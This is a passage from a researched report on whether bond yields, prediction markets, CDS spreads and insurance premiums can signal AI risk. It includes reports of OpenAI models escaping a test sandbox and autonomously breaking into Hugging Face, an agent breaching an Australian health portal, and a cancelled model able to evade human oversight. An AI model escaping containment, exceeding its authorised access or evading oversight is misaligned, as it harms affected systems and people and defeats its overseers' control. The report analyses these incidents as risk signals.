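Under the formula, lower yields mean investors expect less growth or less chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi tried to measure the change using the rates that TIPS imply for lending starting ten years from now. Uncertainty about AI-driven growth builds up over time, so a change in that uncertainty should affect distant years more than nearer ones. They found that yields fell roughly equally across all years, which points to a change in expected growth or extreme outcomes rather than in uncertainty.

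If growth expectations explain the whole fall, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming an aversion of 2. If extreme outcomes explain it, the average release lowered their yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by the aversion. An extreme outcome here is any event after which money no longer matters, such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

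The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Unless that probability rose again between releases, investors must have put it at nearly 3% or more before ChatGPT, which implies about a 60% chance within 30 years. The 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the combined contribution of impatience and growth would have had to be negative. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

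The fall in yields also counts against using them as a warning of AI risk. If faster AI progress had made investors more afraid of extinction, and nothing else had changed, yields would have risen.

#### Rival explanations

One alternative is Maresca's model, in which AI news makes buyers of safe bonds expect to be poorer. In a related explanation by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains from AI go to rich households that save much of their income, which pushes interest rates down.

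A third explanation is that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. Some evidence against this is that spreads on five-year credit default swaps on American government debt mostly did not respond to the releases, although five-year bond yields fell.

Some of the fall in long-term yields around model releases may come from a lower term premium, which is the reward for holding long-term bonds. The investment firm PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that lower term premiums account for around half of the fall. If so, changes in investors' expectations would account for less of it.

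None of these explanations clearly shows why yields fell on signs of faster progress but did not rise on signs of slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the releases that suggested faster progress and 0.5 points around the others.

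The same data have led to opposite conclusions. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also reported falling yields in its abstract. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted that abstract and answered the title's question with "No", since the simple model linked the fall to lower growth expectations or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI moved at all.

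#### Open and closed models

According to Andrews and Farboodi, the economist Daniel Björkegren (2026) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, the pattern was similar but less significant, as one would expect if open releases push yields up.

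Investors may think open models are more dangerous because no company can withdraw them, or they may expect open models to spread the economic benefits further because they are cheap to use. Either belief would raise the real rate.

### Assets that are worthless after extinction

Andrews and Farboodi also point out that only some prices can work as an indicator. For example, a 20% chance of extinction within 20 years takes 20% off the price of a bond that makes a single payment at the end of that period. This holds whether the payment is fixed in dollars or linked to inflation, because either would be worthless after extinction.

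| | No extinction risk | 20% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bond | 40 | 32 |
| Inflation-linked bond | 65 | 52 |
| Ratio of the prices | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The ratio does not change, however likely extinction is. It depends only on what investors expect if people survive and money still matters.

Andrews and Farboodi tested their own result by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds around the releases. If changing fears of extinction, or hopes of abundance, explained the whole fall in yields, the ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked prices should have stayed the same. It rose at maturities of nine years and more, so some other belief must have changed too, perhaps about inflation. The rise was only marginally significant at most of those maturities, and it doesn't show that beliefs about extinction stayed the same.

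By this argument, the gap between a company's bond yield and a government's yield at the same maturity contains no information about extinction, because both bonds would become worthless together. The same is true of CDS spreads and contracts on AI events. These prices can still reflect disasters that people survive, in which a company defaults while the government continues to pay.

An indicator of extinction risk has to compare money now with money later, as a real interest rate does. But real interest rates also depend on expected growth. One could try to subtract that effect using growth forecasts from surveys. If the 30-year real yield rises by 3 points while forecasters raise expected growth by one point, the amount left after the subtraction depends on the assumed aversion to uneven consumption.

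| Assumed aversion | Rise explained by growth | Rise left for extinction risk and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 1 point | 2 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 3 points | none |

All four values lie within the range economists use, and with the same market data they give estimates of added extinction risk from zero to 2.5% a year. The remainder also includes changes in government borrowing, investment and precautionary saving.

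A high threshold would avoid most false alarms, but rates would cross it only if investors were extremely afraid. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used. For extinction risk alone to lift the 30-year yield from 1.6% to 5%, investors would have to believe the chance of extinction within 30 years was about 64%.

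## Prediction markets, company credit and other prices as indicators of AI risk

Long-term interest rates reflect many things besides fear of AI, so a price tied to a single AI event looks more useful. Prediction markets supply such prices. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known, people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen by a certain date. Other possible indicators are the credit default swap (CDS) spreads and share prices of companies that borrow to build AI.

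### From price to probability

A "Yes" contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract does the opposite. People conventionally read a Yes price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, as HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) explains. Buyers and sellers quote slightly different prices, so analysts usually take the midpoint.

Fees distort the prices of unlikely events most. Suppose a Yes contract costs 3 cents, a No contract costs 97 cents, and the platform charges 1 cent per trade. A trader who puts the chance at 2% expects a No contract to return 98 cents, but would pay 98 cents for it including the fee, and so has no expected profit. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents, 50% above the trader's estimate. At a price near 50 cents, a 1-cent error would be only about 2% of the price.

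Time matters more for AI, because many of the questions are about the next decade. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that an event will happen within ten years, the contract pays out at the end of that period, and a safe bond pays 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or 67.6 cents, today, so

price = 0.50 × 67.6 cents = 33.8 cents.

Anyone who took the price for the probability would read 34% instead of 50%.

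If the platform sells Yes and No contracts in pairs for $1 and pays no interest, the price can also be too high. The pair is worth 67.6 cents today, so two traders will together pay $1 for it only if their estimates of the event's probability differ by at least 48 percentage points. Someone who is certain that the event won't happen and buys No for more than 67.6 cents would earn less than the bond pays, so a Yes price of 32 cents could persist even if most people thought the event impossible.

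Traders who use a contract as insurance also move its price. An edition of *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, quotes an example from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An investor's biotech shares will be worth $80 to $120 if one party wins an election and $60 to $100 if the other does. A $10 bet on the second party at even odds makes the range $70 to $110 whichever party wins. The investor may accept a somewhat unfair price for that safety, so the price can include a risk premium, as a CDS spread does.

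#### Disputed wording

At Kalshi, a member of staff decides whether the event being bet on happened. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. An earlier edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects cases that went wrong. When American special forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to control territory. In another case, a research institute's map briefly and wrongly showed that Russia had taken a Ukrainian town, and Polymarket paid the traders who had bet that it would.

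Contracts on AI can also lead to disputes over what counts as the event. By June 2026 traders had put almost $3 million into a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would release its model Claude Mythos. On 9 June Anthropic released a more limited related model called Fable. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, the market's managers then added that any model Anthropic described as "Mythos-class" would count, which angered those who had bet on another date. Holders of credit default swaps on Credit Suisse had a similar dispute, but theirs went to a standing committee that applied a standard contract.

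### Which prediction markets inform anyone

Asterisk (2026) published a study of whether prediction markets are useful to anyone except the bettors. Its author, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He started with about 194,000 contracts traded on Kalshi and Polymarket between January 2024 and early March 2026. He removed those on sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and similar subjects, sorted the rest with AI tools, and kept 6,797 as potentially useful.

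Of these, 2,821 contracts monitor risks such as wars and disease outbreaks, and traders had put $3.8 billion into them. The median risk contract had a volume of $82,000. Newspapers quoted the contracts on the 2026 Iran war, and energy traders and shipping companies could use them. But a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a meaningful price. The study therefore finds "useful monitoring of risks, but not detection of them", which seriously limits the contracts' value as early warnings.

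Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. The study mentions a contract on an American bank failure as an example of risk monitoring but does not measure accuracy on bank failures separately, so it cannot show whether prediction markets would have predicted them better than CDS spreads.

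#### Rare events

In individual cases, prediction markets have both underestimated and overestimated disease risks. In December 2021, Kalshi's price implied a 3% chance that German COVID cases would exceed a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases exceeded it. Contracts of this kind attracted only about $8,000 each. In May 2026, after an outbreak on a cruise ship, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance of a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* quotes an infectious-disease researcher who considered the chance "very, very low". An epidemiologist thought such bets reflected public anxiety.

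The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability examined Kalshi's prices on the day before 645 American primary elections. In the competitive ones, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied. A Polymarket spokesperson claimed 98% accuracy one day before elections, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (2026). That figure doesn't show how accurate the prices are for rare events, because most races have an obvious winner by then.

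Average accuracy scores have the same weakness. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If an event happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always gives 0%, and so never gives a warning, scores 0.0100, almost as good as the 0.0099 scored by one who always gives the correct 1%.

Checking calibration requires a large sample. Among 100 independent contracts that each have a true probability of 3%, anywhere from zero to seven events would be unremarkable. Contracts on AI are also not independent, since a single new model could make many events more likely at once.

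### The contracts on AI

The table lists contracts on AI from 2026. Its figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) and *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) and Astral Codex Ten. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

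| Event | Date of price | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses AI training by 31 October | 10 October | 40% | not reported |
| The "AI bubble" bursts by the end of 2026 | 10 October | 6% | not reported |
| The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" survives | early 2026 | 28% | not reported |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | April | 15% | not reported |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | April | 26% | not reported |
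| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | April | 44% | not reported |
| Claude is the top-ranked AI at the end of 2026 | 14 August | 66% | $8.7 million |
| Timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing | 28 October | not reported | $6 million |

Traders in AI contracts mostly bet on commercial questions. None of these contracts pays out if an AI system harms someone, and the only one on government action concerns a dispute over military contracts. Asterisk counted a few dozen AI contracts with a total volume of $25 million, less than 1% of the volume in its risk contracts. It judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy, partly because they rely on public votes to rank models.

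The pause contract comes closest to a safety signal, but its price is hard to interpret. It could rise because Anthropic's models had become more dangerous or because the company had become more careful.

The three AGI prices form a curve, as CDS spreads do. In April they implied a hazard rate of about 22% a year for the rest of 2026 and about 14% a year after that. In a bank's CDS curve, a higher near-term rate would mean that traders see the danger as close. Here it may only mean that traders discount a payment in 2029, or do not bother to correct a price that is a few cents too high. The contract also depends on what OpenAI chooses to announce, which may not match what its models can do.

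#### Forecasting sites that pay no trading profit

Metaculus scores its volunteers on accuracy, and they do not trade with one another. Nobody has to tie up money for ten years, so discounting does not lower a long-range forecast. But a volunteer with better information earns no trading profit by correcting the crowd's forecast.

According to Asterisk, Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years but has had minimal influence on institutions. Asterisk could not establish whether real-money markets are more accurate, because too few of their questions overlap with those on Metaculus or on Manifold, where people bet play money.

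The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when no money is at stake. In early 2026 Manifold put the chance that the American midterm elections would not count as "free and fair" at 41%. Metaculus put the chance that they would at 92%, but under its wording they could still count if observers noted isolated problems.

### Why a contract on extinction cannot reward the winner

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2040 is worth nothing to a trader who holds it until it settles, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody would be left to collect. A "No" contract is worth the same as a safe bond, because it pays in every outcome where anyone is alive to use the money. A "Yes" price near zero would therefore reflect traders' understanding of the payout rules and wouldn't show that they thought the risk was low.

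A buyer of a prediction-market contract on human extinction could profit only by selling it to others who became worried in time, as with a bet against long-term bonds, so the price would depend on guesses about their behaviour. Metaculus can host a question about extinction, but it cannot score anyone who correctly predicts it.

#### Loans repaid only if the world survives

The worried person can instead take money now and repay it only if people are still around. If a safe bond pays 4% a year, a lender of $100 who wants to break even needs a repayment after ten years of

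$148 / (1 − chance of extinction).

A lender who puts the chance at 1% would ask for at least $150, and a borrower who puts it at 30% would promise up to $211. If they agree on $175, the loan implies a 15% chance.

The weakness is that the price also reflects the borrower's own credit risk. If the borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting each year and the lender would recover nothing, a lender with no fear of AI would still ask for $181. That price could be misread as an 18% risk of extinction. The lender would also need to be confident that someone who expects the world to end will save enough to repay.

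#### Contracts on smaller incidents

A contract on an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs over $1 billion could pay its winners, and a series of such contracts would eventually produce a record to check. But using their prices to estimate the risk of a much larger disaster would require an assumption about how the two are related. Smaller incidents could become more common simply because more companies use AI, or less common because developers had learned to prevent them.

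Some traders can also influence the outcome. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase once read a list of words at the end of an earnings call because people had bet on whether he would say them. He called it trolling, but a contract on cyberattacks could reward someone for launching an attack.

#### Conditional markets

A conditional market cancels all bets if its condition is not met. Prices in two such markets could give the chance of a serious incident if AI companies pause and the chance if they do not. Astral Codex Ten calls confounding the "fatal flaw" of this design, because whatever leads companies to pause or not may also affect the chance of an incident.

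Suppose there is a 25% chance of a dangerous year. Companies pause in 80% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones, and a pause always reduces the risk.

| | If they pause | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident in a dangerous year | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of an incident in a safe year | 4% | 6% |
| Price of the conditional contract | 23% | 8% |

The prices make pauses look harmful because most pauses happen in dangerous years. Astral Codex Ten suggests a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first prices will be just before the decision. By then, traders should know whether the year is dangerous. The expected prices average 10.5% with a pause and 14.5% without one, which correctly favours the pause. This fix fails if the companies know about a danger that traders do not, which is likely with unreleased models.

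#### Insurance premiums

When a company insures against damage by AI, the premium can be a fair measure of the risk of ordinary accidents, because the insurer has to estimate how often it will pay and can compare each year's claims with its premiums. But the premium contains almost no information about how bad the worst accidents might be, because policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss would add $1 million to the premium, and so would a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. Cover against a disaster that would also bankrupt the insurer is worth little, so it should add little to the premium.

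### Credit default swaps on companies that build AI

Company credit trades in far larger amounts than AI event contracts do. From January to late October 2026, traders exchanged $176 billion of CDS on the ten largest cloud companies and chipmakers, more than eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*.

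The table gives five-year spreads in basis points for 2026. The July figures come from Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies*. Most of the October figures come from Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, but Alphabet's comes from Business Standard. The November figures come from *KI-Schulden* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the shortcut formula to the November spread with a 40% recovery rate.

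| Company | Late July | October | Late November | Default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (data centres) | 855 | over 1,000 | 1,314 | 67% |
| SoftBank (investor in OpenAI) | – | 424 | 501 | 34% |
| Oracle (cloud computing) | 215 | 288 | 356 | 26% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | 67 | 84 | 94 | 8% |

CoreWeave is losing money and owed about $47 billion at the end of September. Its interest bill for the third quarter was $846 million.

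Oracle's spread had been only 125 basis points in November 2025, and even then much of the rise came from hedging. Banks were lending tens of billions of dollars to build data centres for Oracle to rent, and bought protection in case it failed to pay the rent. The Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025) reports Morgan Stanley's view that these lenders were probably a main cause of the surge in trading. Other buyers were betting against the AI boom in general. Few expected Oracle to default soon, according to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*, but its spread would probably jump if confidence in AI faltered. The previous record for Oracle's spread was 198 basis points in 2008, and the company did not default then.

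#### Commercial default and harm to others

These spreads measure only the risk of commercial default, so an AI system could do great harm to other people without changing its developer's spread, as long as the developer did not have to pay for the damage or could easily afford to. The spread and the danger should often move in opposite directions.

| Event | Spreads of AI borrowers | Risk of harm to others |
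|---|---|---|
| Customers buy less AI than expected | Rise | Probably falls |
| Developers slow down for safety | Rise | Probably falls |
| More powerful models sell very well | Fall | May rise |
| A court makes a developer pay for a disaster | Rise | The harm has already happened |

SoftBank's shares closed 10.7% lower on Monday 14 September 2026, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. Over the weekend, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had supported a more measured pace of AI development for safety reasons. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to those calls, but a possible delay to OpenAI's stock-market listing and SoftBank's heavy borrowing could also explain it. If the calls did cause the fall, investors valued SoftBank less because AI might become safer and less profitable.

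In November, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.6% the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at 34% above their offer price (NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's 16% Rout Puts Its $64.6 Billion OpenAI Bet Under The Scanner* (2026)). Reports attributed the fall to worries about the return on AI investment, and neither move is evidence about AI safety.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The event has a clear date, so it is possible to test whether market prices moved beforehand, as with bank failures.

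- **7 July.** The tests began, according to OpenAI's technical report, as News Anyway's *Citrini Research Tips Cybersecurity Stocks for the Agentic AI Era* (2026) relates.
- **9–13 July.** The models carried out about 17,600 actions, from first reaching the internet to breaking into Hugging Face. Moise (2026), in *Inteligența artificială a acționat singură timp de patru zile*, takes the dates from Hugging Face's analysis.
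- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- **19–20 July.** OpenAI stopped the tests and concluded that its own models were probably responsible.

No price clearly moved in advance because of the attack. The most suggestive move was in Nvidia's five-year CDS spread, which rose from about 40 basis points at the start of July to 82 on July 27. A third of that rise came on the last day, after Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was preparing commitments that could be worth more than $750 billion. Protos attributes the jump to doubts about whether Nvidia could afford them. Protos does not give daily spreads, so the rest of the rise could have come before or after the attack was disclosed.

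Shares in cybersecurity companies did rise before the attack. A Goldman Sachs basket of them roughly doubled between early April and late September, according to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks*. The rise began when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills. Investors had therefore learned from public news that AI would make break-ins more common, but the rise did not indicate that an attack would involve OpenAI or Hugging Face, or that it would happen in July. The rise also reflected expected sales of security software. Not all cybersecurity companies benefited. In early August, Zscaler's shares were down 26% for the year, while those of Palo Alto Networks were up 95%.

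The reaction after the disclosure is no clearer. Mint described SoftBank's fall on 14 September as its steepest since late June, so the shares had no larger one-day fall between the July disclosures and that date. This suggests that the break-in worried investors in SoftBank, a big backer of OpenAI, less than the later proposal to slow down. Cybersecurity shares led the Nasdaq 100 index that week. Asianet Newsable's *ZS, CRWD, PANW Stock In Focus* quotes an investment chief who was much more worried about costly security failures than about AI ending humanity.

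On 28 September Palo Alto Networks gained 4.6% and Zscaler 3.3%. OpenAI had announced that day that it was cancelling the release of a model that could evade human oversight, and Nvidia had also launched a security project with over 100 organisations. Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains As Nvidia's AI Agent Safety Push* (2026) mentions both events, but the day's prices do not show how much each affected the shares.

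The attack was a hard test of market prices as a warning signal, because almost no one could have traded on it. The models acted without human direction, and OpenAI began stopping the tests only six days after the attack had ended. By contrast, Bear Stearns's lenders and clients had months to doubt the firm and act on their doubts.

### How the AI signals compare with those for banks

The table compares what traders and researchers have to work with in each case.

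| | Large bank | Company that borrows to build AI | Harm from an AI system | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined failure | Credit event | Credit event | Depends on each contract's wording | Clear, but nobody would be left to confirm it |
| Payout | Loss on the insured debt | Loss on the insured debt | Fixed sum, if a contract exists | None that a winner could use |
| Past failures | Dozens in each large study | Thousands of company defaults | Few, and mostly recent | None |
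| Public accounts | Quarterly | Quarterly, if listed | None | None |

A company that borrows to build AI resembles a bank on all four points. Its credit spread is in one respect easier to interpret than a bank's, because investors have less reason to expect a state rescue. But the spread only indicates the risk that the company will default on its debt.

The definition is the easiest of the four to improve for harm from AI systems. An exchange could write a standard contract with a fixed list of incidents and a standing committee, as the swap industry did. But the swap industry had decades of bankruptcy law to draw on and still had to rewrite its definitions after the nationalisation of SNS Bank.

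The lack of past AI catastrophes is harder to overcome. Kerry could calculate true and false positive rates because 31 banks in the sample had failed, but the CDS threshold still stopped working after 2009. Without past catastrophes, there is no true positive rate, so nobody can calculate how much a price of 5% should raise an observer's estimate of the risk. Data from smaller incidents could be available within a few years, but it would only calibrate a signal for smaller incidents.

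The other large gap is in what AI developers have to disclose. Silicon Valley Bank published its bond losses every quarter, and a short seller could compare them with its capital. Anthropic has to publish its revenue and debts because it is a listed company, but no accounting rule requires a developer to report what its unreleased models can do or how often they escape control. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the government confirmed it only in late September. During those three months, traders had no published figure from which they could have inferred the breach.
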